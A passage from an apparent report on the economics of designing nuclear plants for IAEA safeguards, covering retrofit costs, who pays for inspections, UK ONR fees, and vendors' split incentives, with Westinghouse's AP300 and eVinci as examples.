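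The test in the previous section assumes that the owner pays the cost of early work, E, only once. J-MOX shows that the owner may have to pay part of it again if the project slips. A cable duct or a reserved room will still be useful after a ten-year pause, but a computer bought for that room probably will not. The sensible course for a project with an uncertain schedule is to fix the space and the interfaces early and buy the electronics late.

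Engineers found some of Rokkasho's problems only when they ran the equipment, a test J-MOX has not yet faced. In 2024, 18 years after the joint committee first met, the IAEA was still working out how to securely split the signals from one of JNFL's own measuring systems.

### Retrofitted monitoring and the three-year rule

Reprocessing and MOX plants are rare. A more common kind of retrofit followed the IAEA's decision in the 1980s to consider unattended monitoring on a large scale. According to Mayhew, the IAEA judged that it could install such a system wherever savings from reduced inspections would cover the cost within three years. Mayhew quotes former IAEA officials who accepted that circumstances had required the retrofits but called them "costly, time consuming" and disruptive for operators. They also thought the compromises needed to fit equipment into existing plants had made the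 safeguards less effective.

If the estimates were right, the retrofits that met the three-year rule were expensive but good investments, because a system that pays for itself in three years returns a third of its cost each year. But the officials' complaint is that the same systems would have been cheaper and better in a plant designed for them.

Because of the rule, some of the cost of late safeguards also goes unrecorded. Suppose a monitoring system would save $200,000 a year in inspections, and would cost $300,000 as part of the original design or $900,000 as a retrofit (all invented figures). The designed-in system would pay for itself in a year and a half. The retrofit would take four and a half years, so it fails the rule and never happens. The accounts show no retrofit, but inspections go on costing an extra $200,000 a year. A total of completed retrofits would leave out plants like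 this one, as well as Tokai's sampling system.

Operators do not always want to replace inspectors with instruments, though. At a 2010 meeting in Washington, Peter Friend, then head of security and safeguards at the uranium enrichment company Urenco, said the company preferred frequent visits to intrusive, untested monitoring equipment, because new equipment could raise the capital cost of a plant and delay its construction (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011, *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards*). Installing the instruments earlier would not remove this objection for an operator in Urenco's position.

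### Early planning without a comparison plant

At the same meeting, Michael McMahon of the nuclear company AREVA described MELOX, a French MOX fuel plant where Euratom's inspectors took part during construction. The inspectors learned how the plant worked and used equipment and production data that the operator already had. McMahon said Euratom met all its objectives without reducing the plant's output, but he gave no cost figures and was speaking for the company that had built the plant. MELOX is an example of planning safeguards during construction, and McMahon expected similar benefits from involving inspectors earlier, in the design phase.

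Whitlock, then at the Canadian reactor developer AECL, reported on work from an earlier stage. His team took a new CANDU design, listed the ways someone might divert fuel from it and ranked them by simple judgement. This took little time or money and identified features worth changing. It supports a low value for E, at least for a company that already knew its reactor type well, but it does not show how much the changes saved.

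None of these plants has a close match that differs only in when safeguards were planned. The closest pair is Tokai and Rokkasho, both Japanese reprocessing plants. Rokkasho started planning safeguards earlier and its safeguards cost far more, but the comparison doesn't show that early planning raises costs, because Rokkasho is eight times the size, was designed for digital systems, and had inspectors who wanted far more data. MELOX and J-MOX are both MOX fuel plants, but MELOX dealt with Euratom, and J-MOX has yet to open.

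A case history can establish that a change came late, what caused it and who had to do the work. Measuring the saving would require an estimate of what the same plant would have cost with better planning. At Rokkasho, that estimate would have to separate the effect of late decisions from the effects of the sheaths, the forum's bad advice and the plant's size. People also tend to write lessons-learned reports about difficult projects, and rarely about plants where a technician could easily add a camera. The US government called the 2010 meeting partly to promote safeguards by design, but the participants still wanted someone to find specific examples in which it had saved a company time and money.

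Reprocessing is also an extreme case. Lockwood and colleagues report that inspecting Tokai and Rokkasho in full operation could take up to 20% of the IAEA's inspection effort. An ordinary power reactor has no tanks of dissolved plutonium, so most of what went wrong at Rokkasho could not happen there, and the cost of acting late should be much smaller. Rokkasho is a better guide for the vendor of a molten salt reactor, whose fuel is also liquid. That vendor may send its drawings to the IAEA early and find, as JNFL did, that the agency cannot yet tell it what to build.

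## Who pays for safeguards at a nuclear plant

The operator, the State and the IAEA each pay for part of the safeguards at a plant, under basic rules that date from 1972. These rules matter to the cost-saving argument because a party gains from early planning only if it would otherwise have paid for the late changes or the extra inspections.

### The expense rules in the model agreement

Under the IAEA's model agreement, the IAEA and the State each pay to carry out their own responsibilities. The IAEA pays its inspectors. The State is responsible for the national system of accounting for nuclear material, but the operator usually pays for the measurements and records that the system requires at each plant.

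Two exceptions favour the State and its companies. If an inspector asks for additional measurements or samples, the IAEA pays for them. If the State or a company under its jurisdiction incurs "extraordinary expenses" because of a specific IAEA request, the IAEA reimburses them, but only if it agreed to do so in advance. The model text does not define "extraordinary", so reimbursement depends mainly on that agreement. An operator that does the work before the IAEA agrees to pay probably has no claim.

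Under *Expenses* (1980), a US federal regulation in the online eCFR, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells a plant which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to cover and how to document an inspector's request. It also helps the plant with its claim.

These rules do little for an owner who plans early. The IAEA normally makes a specific request once it has a particular plant to inspect. An owner who adds spare cable ducts to the drawings years before that, on general advice, has no request to base a claim on. An owner who has to cut into a wall of a finished plant to run cables at least has a chance of reimbursement.

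Unlike a member State, a State outside the IAEA must repay the agency's safeguards expenses in full. That gives its government a direct financial reason to want plants that are quick to inspect. Almost all States with power reactors are members, so this incentive is rare.

### Equipment, staff time and lost output

The model agreement lets the IAEA use its own measuring and surveillance equipment, and install it at a plant if the subsidiary arrangements allow. Since each side pays to meet its own responsibilities, the IAEA normally buys, maintains and replaces its cameras, seals and detectors.

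Responsibility for everything around the equipment is less clear. The model text does not mention the bracket, light, electricity or cable route that a camera needs, but it obliges the State to take the steps inspectors need to work effectively. This suggests that the State's side, which in practice usually means the operator, should provide these things. If a camera fails after ten years, the IAEA supplies a new one, but if the new model needs a bigger cabinet, the operator probably has to make room for it. The parties can also negotiate a different split, as they did at Rokkasho.

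Operators also supply staff to escort the inspectors, fetch records and prepare for the stocktaking, and the IAEA does not normally pay for their time. The model agreement limits this burden by requiring the IAEA to avoid undue interference in the running of plants and to arrange its visits to cause as little inconvenience as possible.

Lost output could cost far more than staff time. If an inspection delays the restart of a 1,000-megawatt reactor by six hours, and electricity sells at $50 per megawatt-hour, the operator loses $300,000 in sales. The IAEA must reimburse expenses, but the model text does not mention lost revenue. A State can bring a claim against the IAEA under international law for damage that safeguards cause, but few governments would do so over six hours of lost sales.

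| Cost | Who normally pays |
|---|---|
| The plant's own measurements, records and reports | Operator |
| Inspectors' pay and travel | IAEA |
| IAEA cameras, seals and detectors, including upkeep and replacement | IAEA |
| Space, power, lighting and cable routes for that equipment | Usually the operator |
| Extra measurements or samples that an inspector requests | IAEA |
| Other unusual work that the IAEA specifically requests | IAEA if it agreed in advance, otherwise the operator |
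| Escorts, preparation and lost output | Operator |
| The State authority's work | Operators or taxpayers, depending on the country |
| Joint-use equipment | Whoever the parties agree on |

For the owner, early planning therefore mostly affects the cost of infrastructure, escorts and lost output. A design that halves the number of inspection visits saves the owner some staff time, but most of the saving in inspectors' pay and travel goes to the IAEA.

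### How the United Kingdom charges operators

The United Kingdom has used both government funding and operator fees to pay for the State authority's work. When the country left Euratom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over safeguards, and the government paid for the new system at first. This funding was due to stop at the end of March 2022, according to The Energyst's *Nuclear safeguards fees consultation*, a trade press report. Since April 2022 ONR has recovered most of the cost from operators, although the government agreed after feedback from industry to keep funding some activities, according to ONR's *Government response* (2021). Japan's government went further than the UK's by helping to pay for the safeguards project at Rokkasho.

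The UK government (2021) justified the change by treating operators as recipients of a service and pointing out that they already paid for safety and security regulation. Operators might reply that they never asked for the service, and that other governments benefit most from knowing where Britain's plutonium is. But the nuclear industry depends on international trade, which would be much harder without safeguards, so operators benefit too.

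ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) puts the cost of safeguards regulation at £7.26 million, of which ONR charged operators £7.1 million, up from £6.66 million the year before. ONR did not recover the full cost because it does not charge operators for the declining value of a safeguards asset that the government paid for before the fees began. Safeguards made up about 7% of ONR's fee income, and charges for security regulation were twice as high. Safeguards regulation cost less than the £9.1 million a year that the government forecast in 2018, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

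ONR bases each operator's bill on the time its staff record against that operator, rather than charging a fixed daily rate. It adds overheads in the same proportion and passes on the cost of any outside contracts. ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* (2018), which predates the safeguards fees, explains why ONR rejected a set price per inspector day. Taxpayers would have to cover the gap if the price was too low, and if it was too high, the surplus would go to the Treasury and ONR could not refund it.

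Charging by time gives operators some reason to want a plant that is easy to regulate. Suppose one operator accounts for 10% of the recorded safeguards time. Ignoring outside contracts, it would pay about £710,000 of the £7.1 million. If a better layout halved the time ONR spent on it, and ONR's total costs stayed the same, its bill would fall to about £374,000. The other operators would pay the £336,000 difference. There would be no overall saving until ONR needed fewer staff or gave them other work.

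The fees also leave out operators' own spending on compliance. In July 2026 the UK brought in amended safeguards regulations that move operators from a form inherited from Euratom to the IAEA's design information questionnaires. Operators told the government that they would have to update management systems and training, and the government extended the transition from two years to three. It also decided to require operators to keep safeguards records for 30 years instead of 5, which is the minimum in the model agreement. Some operators worried about new charges for ONR's work under the amendments, but the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) describes the charges as minimal because the work will be occasional.

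The fee rules may change again. The government planned to review them during 2026, and in its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) ONR promises operators greater certainty about costs.

None of the fees that British operators pay to ONR go to the IAEA. Because the United Kingdom is a nuclear-weapon State, an operator there can pay ONR every year without an IAEA inspector visiting. The fees are a guide to the cost of a national system but a poor one to the cost of international inspection.

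### The IAEA's budget and the reactors to come

The IAEA pays for its own safeguards work mainly from its regular budget, to which member States contribute largely according to national income. A State that builds ten reactors that are hard to safeguard therefore pays hardly any more than if it had built none. Member States have long held the budget close to "zero real growth", so it rises little faster than inflation.

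Governments also help voluntarily. Some give extra money or run support programmes that develop instruments for inspectors. Others provide "cost-free experts", specialists who work at the IAEA at their own government's expense. This help is valuable but less dependable than the regular budget, and donors often have particular projects in mind.

Demand for inspections is likely to grow. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates that the large plants under construction in non-nuclear-weapon States will add around 20 facilities to the IAEA's workload by the early 2030s. India could add seven more if it places all its new plants under safeguards.

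Findlay doubts that the new plants will overwhelm the IAEA. They will open one at a time, and large reactors are usually late (Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took 18 years). A few companies are building almost all of the new plants, mostly to light water designs that inspectors already know. Much of the world's nuclear construction is in nuclear-weapon States, where the IAEA has fewer duties.

Small and advanced reactors are harder to budget for. The IAEA envisages safeguards concepts and model approaches for at least nine types, and specialist work on each has to start long before there is a plant to inspect. It is also unclear whether vendors will put many small reactors on one site or spread them across remote ones. Findlay does not estimate the cost of safeguards by 2050 and notes that the IAEA's staff cannot either.

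If the IAEA's workload grew by 10% while its budget stayed flat in real terms, it would have about 9% less to spend per unit of work. It therefore has a strong interest in designs that need fewer visits, but little money to pay owners for them. Economists call this a split incentive because the party that would pay for a measure is not the one that gains from it.

One idea in Findlay's paper is a newcomers' fund, into which States planning new reactors would pay in advance towards the IAEA's safeguards work in their country. This would shift some of the cost to the States that create it. A flat fee per reactor would raise money, but the fund would encourage designs that are easier to inspect only if the payment depended on how much inspection a design needed.

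### Sharing equipment to share the cost

Joint-use equipment is the most direct way for the IAEA and an operator to share costs. Both need to know how much plutonium is in a tank, for example, so installing two sets of instruments seems wasteful. The model agreement supports some sharing, since it requires the IAEA to make full use of the State's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. But the IAEA's verification must also include independent measurements and observations.

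To stay independent when it shares an instrument with the operator, the IAEA has to authenticate the data, which costs money. It generally needs its own copy of the signal, taken close to the sensor before the operator's computers process it, as well as seals on the cabinets and a digital signature on the data. The model agreement also entitles inspectors to check how the instruments work and watch the operator calibrate them.

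In this invented example, a detector costs $800,000, so separate detectors for the operator and the IAEA cost $1.6 million. Adding authentication to a shared detector costs $300,000 if the designers include it from the start, or $1 million if engineers add it later.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Each party's half |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate detectors | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| One shared detector, authentication designed in | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
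| One shared detector, authentication added later | $1.8 million | $900,000 |

Sharing saves money only if authentication costs less than a second detector. At Rokkasho, authentication cost so much that the IAEA gave up sharing one system. The example assumes an even split, which the model agreement does not require. An operator that needs the detector anyway could offer to pay $800,000 and leave the IAEA to pay for authentication. The IAEA would then get the whole $500,000 saving in the second row, leaving the operator no financial reason to share.

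Sharing equipment with the IAEA has costs beyond the purchase price. If the operator replaces a part or updates the software, the IAEA may have to check and seal the system again. When a shared detector breaks down, both the operator and the IAEA lose their readings, and inspectors may have to come and measure the material another way. They need to agree in advance who repairs it and how quickly, because an operator that can run the plant without the detector may be slow to fix it.

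Sharing also works only for equipment that both the operator and the inspectors need. An operator has limited use for a camera meant to show whether the operator has secretly moved fuel, so there is much less to share at an ordinary power reactor than at a reprocessing plant.

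## Whether the vendor gains from the saving

The vendor has sold the plant by the time inspectors arrive, so it bears none of the running costs of inspection. It would have to pay engineers to produce a better design, but most of the savings would go to the operator, the State and the IAEA. Rented housing has the same split incentive, because the landlord would have to buy the insulation but the tenant would get the lower heating bill.

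Premise 3 of the cost-saving argument, that the party that fixes the design gets the saving, is false here unless some of the money reaches the vendor through the contract, the price or later orders. Bjornard and colleagues found in 2010 that owners tend to ignore the IAEA's costs. The vendor is even further removed from the saving, because it pays neither the IAEA's costs nor the owner's. According to Canadian Nuclear FAQ's *Why should safeguards by design be a global effort?*, a page written from inside the IAEA, safeguards are legally the operator's obligation and have historically not been "high on the radar" of nuclear designers. Yet safeguards by design ultimately relies on those designers, as Seward and colleagues observed in 2012, so their incentives matter most.

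### How much of the saving reaches the vendor

The earlier test for early work counted costs and savings for everyone together. To apply it to the vendor alone, multiply the saving by s, the share of it that reaches the vendor:

E < s × p × (R + D) / (1 + r)^t

In the invented example, the early work cost $2 million and the expected saving was worth about $6.5 million today. If a fifth of that saving reaches the vendor (s = 0.2), the vendor would spend $2 million to gain $1.3 million, so it will sensibly decline, although the parties together would have been $4.5 million better off. The vendor breaks even when its share reaches about 31%.

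The vendor's share of the saving depends heavily on the construction contract. Suppose the need for the retrofit arises before the vendor hands over the plant and, as before, the work costs $10 million and the delay costs the owner $30 million.

| Contract | Vendor's loss if the retrofit happens | s | Expected saving to the vendor today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays all costs plus a 10% margin | None (gains $1 million) | −2.5% | −$0.2 million |
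| Fixed price, owner bears the delay | $10 million | 25% | $1.6 million |
| Fixed price, vendor bears a tenth of the delay | $13 million | 32.5% | $2.1 million |
| Fixed price, vendor bears the whole delay | $40 million | 100% | $6.5 million |

Only the last two contracts give the vendor a reason to spend the $2 million. A fixed price is not enough, because most of the late cost in the example is delay, which falls on the owner. The first contract rewards the vendor for leaving safeguards until late. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar problem in security, where the vendor may earn more by choosing an expensive component if the owner bears its cost and there is no fixed price or cost sharing.

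Even a fixed price may not cover safeguards. If the contract treats an IAEA request as a change by the customer, the vendor can bill for it, as in the first row. If the request comes after handover, the owner pays under any of these contracts, unless the vendor has promised to cover it.

### Making the vendor share the late cost

Nelson and colleagues recommend that vendors and owners share liability, citing the example of bank cash machines. In the United States, regulations required the bank to prove that a disputed withdrawal was not fraud, or not its fault. The banks could fix the machines and had to pay when they failed, so they invested in safer ones. British banks could leave customers, who knew nothing about how the machines worked, to prove the fraud. The American banks ended up with lower fraud costs, although the rules were harsher on them.

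A nuclear contract could do the same by making the vendor pay part of any safeguards retrofit in, say, the first ten years. The vendor would want a higher price in return, and the owner should be willing to pay it if the clause prevents retrofits. But a bank controls its own machines, whereas the IAEA decides what equipment it wants at a plant, sometimes late. A vendor asked to insure against that decision might charge more than the protection is worth, or refuse.

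Long-term service contracts, the other remedy that Nelson and colleagues suggest, keep the vendor involved after handover, but the vendor's incentives depend on how it is paid. A vendor that charges for each upgrade earns more from a plant that needs many of them, whereas one paid a fixed annual fee loses profit on every hour spent moving a camera. Nelson and colleagues also warn that a vendor will want to charge the highest premium it can for services, under long contracts that may not suit the owner.

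Part ownership is simpler. A vendor that keeps 20% of the plant gets 20% of whatever the owner saves. This is the s = 0.2 case in the example, and it is still too little.

The vendor could also recover the saving by charging more for a plant that is cheaper to inspect, but only if the buyer can recognise such a plant. Nelson and colleagues compare the security market with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and so refuse to pay extra for good ones. They add that sellers of security may not know how good their product is either. A utility buying its first reactor is in much the same position as the car buyers when it assesses safeguards. It could hire an independent expert, or ask its State authority to look at the design before it signs.

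### Where a new vendor's money goes

Many reactor vendors today are young companies funded by investors, and they have the least to spend at the stage when safeguards planning is cheapest. Nelson and colleagues used past projects and specialists' opinions to estimate how far a typical advanced reactor vendor has progressed with each part of its work by the end of each phase.

| Area of work | Conceptual design | Basic design | Final design | Construction |
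|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 35–45% | 70–80% | 80–85% | 95–100% |
| Licensing | 0–5% | 25–35% | 75–85% | 85–95% |
| Safety | 1–5% | 10–15% | 75–80% | 95–100% |
| Security | 0% | 5–10% | 15–20% | 75–85% |

The order makes sense for a company that has to raise its next round of funding. During conceptual design, the vendor spends on a novel idea and a convincing business plan, because those attract more investment. Later it spends on getting the regulator's approval, which makes investors and customers more confident. It spends only as much on security as approval requires. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site, and the vendor may leave many security details to the company that later applies to build the plant. Some security analysts told Nelson and colleagues that they could "build a security system that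 protects anything", but the remark leaves out the price, which the future owner would pay.

Safeguards are likely to fare worse than security here. An American vendor must at least outline its security to get a design certified, but certification does not depend on how easily the IAEA could inspect the plant. The process and layout are largely fixed by the end of conceptual design, so a vendor following this pattern would make the decisions that matter most for inspectors before starting its safeguards work.

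Shortage of capital also reduces the present value of the saving. Nelson and colleagues expect companies to use discount rates of between 7% and 25%, adding percentage points for the risks of the project. The invented example used 8%. At 25%, avoiding the same retrofit eight years from now is worth only $2.0 million today instead of $6.5 million, so a $2 million investment would make sense only if the vendor received virtually all of the saving. A large utility that borrows at 7% would find the same retrofit well worth preventing.

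### Orders the vendor might win

A vendor can also gain without receiving any part of the saving, if a plant that is easy to inspect wins it more orders, and the amounts at stake are much larger. Suppose a reactor earns its vendor a profit of $50 million, another invented figure. If the profit arrives in eight years and is discounted at 8%, it is worth $27 million today. With s = 0.2, the vendor is $0.7 million short of covering its early work, so the work pays if it raises the chance of one more order by about 2.6 percentage points. A vendor with an unusual reactor and $10 million of early work would need a rise of about 32 points, which is much harder to believe.

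Few buyers are likely to choose a reactor for safeguards features such as camera brackets. Price, financing and the regulator's approval all matter more. But such features need to win the vendor only an occasional close contest to be worthwhile, and a plant that is very awkward to inspect might lose one. Compact designs run the greatest risk. In *Reactor Designer Lessons learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design*, Bredenkamp, Caretti and colleagues describe the AP300, a small reactor that the American company Westinghouse has derived from its larger AP1000. They expect that its tighter buildings will make adding safeguards after final design "a near-impossible task". If they are right, a vendor that waits will lose the customer and bear the whole loss itself.

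Vendors have wanted better evidence than this. *International Development of Safeguards and Security by Design of Nuclear Facilities* (Hebditch, Third and colleagues, 2010) reported industry's view that the practice must improve the plant and save the operator money. At an IAEA workshop in Vienna in October 2008, designers supported the idea and wanted to avoid redesign after the design freeze. They also asked for figures showing that it reduced overall cost, and the workshop's ideal was a process that would not lengthen projects. A salesperson would want the same figures, because the claim that a plant will cost the buyer less to have inspected is weak without them.

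Repeat sales help because the vendor pays for a standard design once. Bredenkamp and colleagues say Westinghouse wants one standard safeguards system for each reactor design, conservative enough to satisfy the rules of many countries, so that its engineers don't have to rework the plant for each customer. If a vendor expects to sell five plants at about the same time, each with an independent 30% chance of coming under safeguards, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Even if the vendor had to correct the design only once, a 20% share of the saving would be worth $3.6 million, more than the $2 million cost.

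Assuming a single correction is deliberately cautious. A vendor that had to retrofit its first plant would presumably change the drawings before it built the sixth, so later plants would not save the full amount again. Standardisation also has limits, because the IAEA may treat identical reactors in two countries differently, and a conservative system will include provisions that some customers never use.

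A vendor can reuse knowledge more easily than hardware. Newcleo, a European company developing a lead-cooled reactor, has submitted its design to Euratom for a safeguards review. Its licensing director, Stéphane Calpena, said in World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review* that the work provides knowledge the company "can leverage in other jurisdictions". A vendor that has explained its fuel route to inspectors once can do so faster the next time, even for a different customer.

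The value of a vendor's reputation is harder to estimate. Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice write in *Decarbonization of the Electric Power Sector and the Challenges Facing Advanced Reactors* that Westinghouse recognises the importance of non-proliferation to the nuclear trade and sees a responsibility to "lead by example". A company that has sold reactors around the world for decades has more to lose from a public dispute with inspectors than one that has yet to sell its first. The IAEA benefits from the caution of established companies, but a newcomer has less reason to be cautious.

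### Whether the design will come under safeguards

Premise 2, that the design will come under safeguards, holds only for some vendors, depending on where they sell. For a vendor whose only customers are American utilities, p is close to zero, because the IAEA inspects few plants in the nuclear-weapon States. Such a vendor gains almost nothing from early work on safeguards, even if its contract gives it 100% of the saving.

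The effect of home sales varies by country. France is also a nuclear-weapon State, but Euratom applies its own safeguards to civilian material there, as it did at the MELOX fuel plant, so a vendor building in France can expect inspectors from the start.

A vendor's past sales can be a poor guide to whether its next customers will need safeguards, as Westinghouse's AP1000 shows. According to Bredenkamp and colleagues, every AP1000 built so far is in the United States or China, which do not require specific IAEA measures at the plants. No AP1000 has fully implemented IAEA safeguards, so Westinghouse has no experience with them to apply to the AP300. It is now working on AP1000 projects in Poland and Bulgaria, where safeguards are compulsory. An estimate of p based on the completed plants would have been near zero, which is too low for these new customers.

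Transportable reactors make the estimate even harder. Westinghouse is developing the eVinci, a microreactor that a factory would assemble and ship. Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice point out that the factory might build or refuel such a reactor in one country for use in another, where the obligations are different. An owner might also move one partway through the life of its fuel, so a reactor that started out in Alaska could come under safeguards in northern Canada long after it was designed.

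The probability also has to include the chance that nobody ever builds the plant. The 30% in the example could be a 60% chance that the first customer is in a State with full safeguards, multiplied by a 50% chance that there is a customer at all. Nelson and colleagues noted in 2024 that no company had yet built a commercial advanced reactor in the United States. They also describe the pebble bed modular reactor, which a government funded through years of physics and safety work before abandoning it in 2010. Some of its researchers took their knowledge to private companies, but any money spent on cable routes for that plant would have been wasted.

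Given this uncertainty, a vendor may prefer to wait for a customer before doing safeguards work. Nelson and colleagues suggest analysing security investments as "real options", a method that puts a value on being able to decide later, when the company knows more about its market. Applied to safeguards, the method shows how a split incentive can make waiting look better than it is. Suppose that doing the work after an order arrives costs $4 million in today's money instead of $2 million. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of an order from a State that requires safeguards, and that one such order in five arrives after the design is fixed and incurs the full late cost of $40 million, or $21.6 million in today's money.

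1. Acting now costs $2 million for certain.
2. If the vendor waits, an order that arrives in time costs $4 million, and an order that arrives too late costs $21.6 million. The average, at four to one, is about $7.5 million.
3. With only a 30% chance of any such order, waiting costs about $2.3 million on average, so the parties together should act now.
4. The vendor bears only a fifth of the late cost, or $4.3 million. Its own average cost of waiting is $1.2 million, so it waits.

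The two answers differ because most of the risk of waiting falls on the future owner, who may not exist yet. A government or a group of likely buyers could act on that owner's behalf, for example by paying part of the $2 million. If they paid $800,000, the vendor would be roughly indifferent.

### Oak Ridge's model and how far it carries over

Nelson and colleagues offer a spreadsheet that vendors can use to make the case for security by design to their own finance departments. The user enters a discount rate, with reasons for it, and the yearly costs and gains for up to 20 years, and the spreadsheet calculates the net present value. The costs are setting up a security programme, maintaining it, extra labour and software. The gains are avoided rework, earlier sales and additional sales, so the owner's savings on running costs count only to the extent that they attract buyers.

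The spreadsheet is a template, so the result depends entirely on what the company enters. The 2024 study gives only one illustration of a vendor's exposure in dollars, and it is weaker than it looks. Nelson and colleagues take a reactor with a budget of $1 billion and add 98%, the size of past American overruns, to get $1.98 billion. They multiply this by 72.9%, the share of design changes for which a designer might be liable, and get $1.44 billion. Assuming that 1% of this concerns security, they conclude that a vendor could avoid $14 million of liability.

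The calculation applies the designer's share to the whole cost of the plant, including the original budget that the owner had agreed to pay. The designer's share of the overrun alone is $714 million, which reduces the avoidable part to about $7 million. The calculation also attributes the whole overrun to design changes. The same study quotes research that puts the direct effect of design changes, even in well-managed projects, at between 2.1% and 21.5% of construction cost. At those percentages, the security part for a $1 billion plant is between $150,000 and $1.6 million. Every version assumes the 1%. At the lower figures, a security programme might still pay for itself, but this would no longer be obvious.

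The study's account of the mismatch between designer and owner applies almost unchanged to safeguards. In both security and safeguards, the vendor pays during design, the owner benefits over decades, and investors and regulators press for other things first. But security savings stay with the owner, while much of the saving from easier inspection goes to the IAEA, which is not a party to the sale.

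The financial gains from security by design carry over less well to safeguards, because security costs an operator much more. Nelson and colleagues estimate that security costs a single-reactor American plant $22 million to $27 million a year, and that one guard post costs about $500,000. These costs give an owner good reason to ask a vendor about guards.

Security also gives the vendor something to sell after handover. Because the vendor holds the safety analysis and the detailed computer model of the plant, it can offer to reassess the defences whenever threats or regulations change. Nelson and colleagues estimate revenue of $100,000 to $1 million a year from a service of this kind, and their later report again presents new revenue as part of the case. The 2024 study concludes that security by design can save "millions of dollars for the owner/operator" while creating "additional profit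 options for the vendor". Safeguards would give the vendor less to sell, because the IAEA normally supplies its own instruments, leaving little beyond the cabinets, cable routes and drawings around them.

### A vendor that decided to go ahead

Westinghouse has nevertheless started a safeguards by design programme for the eVinci. In a conference abstract, its staff members Ezelarab, Grice and Bredenkamp write that the company is taking on requirements and costs that the operator and the State have traditionally borne. They expect this to raise development and production costs, because the designers have to work before anyone knows the customer or the country. They call the economic costs and benefits "still unknown", but say that the promise of overall savings and better access to markets once the reactor is on sale "tipped the incentives".

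This is a company's judgement of its own programme, presented at an international conference on small reactors before the results were in. It supports the claim that a vendor can find the case persuasive enough to commit its own engineers' time, but it does not measure the gain. A vendor that had considered the same work and decided against it would have had little reason to give a talk about it.

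The eVinci also suits the argument better than most reactors, because the features that attract customers also make it hard to inspect. It would travel in four containers, run for at least eight years without refuelling and operate mostly automatically with few people on site. In their full paper, Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice list four areas of concern. Remote sites are hard for inspectors to reach at short notice. With so few staff, the operator would struggle to support an inspection, which would also cost it more. The containers have hardly any spare room for sensors. And the reactor's operating history is harder to compare with the material in its core if it runs intermittently, supplies heat to a factory or moves between sites. If the operator had to hire people just to receive inspectors, the vendor could no longer promise customers a reactor that needs almost no staff. It would bear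 a much larger share of that loss than the vendor of a large plant with hundreds of employees.

Westinghouse can also spread the cost over later projects. Wood, Bredenkamp and Grice say in *Implementing Safeguards by Design for an Advanced Reactor* that the eVinci programme will be the model for all the company's future nuclear facilities. A start-up with one design has nowhere else to use the procedures it writes or the engineers it trains. But even Westinghouse has trouble working out what it is spending. Wood and colleagues list as an open question how to estimate the extra cost of safeguards designed in from the beginning, when there is no separate item to price. They want to settle the economic uncertainty about each safeguards measure as early as possible, and they count the effect on the reactor's business case among the critical issues.

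The first of three principles that Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice set out limits the company's commitment. Under it, safeguards work should not substantially interfere with the schedules for designing and selling the reactor, or with the design of systems critical to safety. (The others are to leave room for unconventional safeguards ideas and to resolve uncertainty early.) The vendor has a clear financial reason for this limit. If a vendor spends $5 million a month on development and early safeguards work holds up its design approval by two weeks, the delay alone costs about $2.3 million, all of which the vendor pays. That is more than the entire budget for early work in the invented example.

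## Safeguards requirements that come after the design is fixed

Premise 4 of the cost-saving argument is that vendors know the requirements in time to design for them. The main obstacle is that the detailed requirements and the layout depend on each other. For example, the IAEA cannot choose a camera's position until the designer has settled the layout, but the designer would like to know the position first. A vendor that keeps to its schedule will usually fix the layout and learn the details afterwards.

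### When the parties settle the facility attachment

The details become final in the facility attachment, which covers one plant in one State. As Bjornard and colleagues explained in 2010, the operator typically writes the first draft and the State authority passes it to the IAEA, which can ask for more information before approving it. Work on the attachment therefore cannot start until the plant has an operator and a host State, and a vendor with a new design and no customer has neither.

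Nuclear companies told Bjornard and colleagues that they wanted the attachment and the safeguards approach settled by the end of preliminary design, when engineers fix the layout. The researchers thought this was probably possible for established designs, because attachments for similar plants tend to look alike. For a new process or a very large plant, the parties may still be changing the attachment during testing and start-up.

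A company selling a standard reactor has often finished designing it by the time a government decides to build, so the State's legal duty to send design information comes too late to affect the design. According to the IAEA's review of Poland's nuclear programme, the Polish government approved the choice of three AP1000 reactors in November 2022. Reactors of that type were already running in China by then. Whitlock acknowledges that installing seals and cameras after the design is finished typically means retrofitting them.

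Slow construction used to make the problem less serious. Reactors often took a decade or more to build, which gave the IAEA time to adapt a safeguards approach from a similar plant. Whitlock warns that the IAEA can't count on having either the time or a similar plant with small modular reactors, which are supposed to be quicker to build and often use unfamiliar technology.

### What the AP300's designers wanted to know

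Westinghouse's AP300 uses ordinary water as coolant, like the AP1000 and most reactors that inspectors visit. But every AP1000 built so far stands in a nuclear-weapon State, so the established design was new to inspectors, and Bredenkamp and colleagues had no fully safeguarded plant to copy.

The designers consulted the IAEA's published guidance, including its 2014 guide for reactor designers, and found that it described the equipment inspectors use but lacked the figures an engineer needs to draw a room. The table compares some of their requests with the 2014 guide's advice.

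| Item | What the AP300's designers wanted | What the 2014 guide offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Positions, supports and minimum brightness | Typical positions, a clear view and "adequate" light |
| Power | Rating and hours of backup | An uninterruptible supply backed by batteries or generators |
| Electronics | Size of cabinets, clearances and data connections | One dedicated room, with some space for later equipment |
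| Cables | Routes and exact wall penetrations | Cabling and penetrations included in the design |
| Inspectors | Office space and working clearances | Safe access to fuel, seals and equipment |

Without these figures, engineers fall back on industrial safety codes for lighting and exit route widths. Bredenkamp and colleagues doubt that these codes are good enough for safeguards. They also worry that IAEA cameras and the plant's own security cameras might block each other's view. If the designers knew the size and position of both sets of cameras, the two systems could share wall penetrations and cable routes while remaining independent. The AP300 has a 72-hour emergency power supply for systems such as lighting, but the designers did not know how much power the IAEA's equipment would need in an emergency, or for how long.

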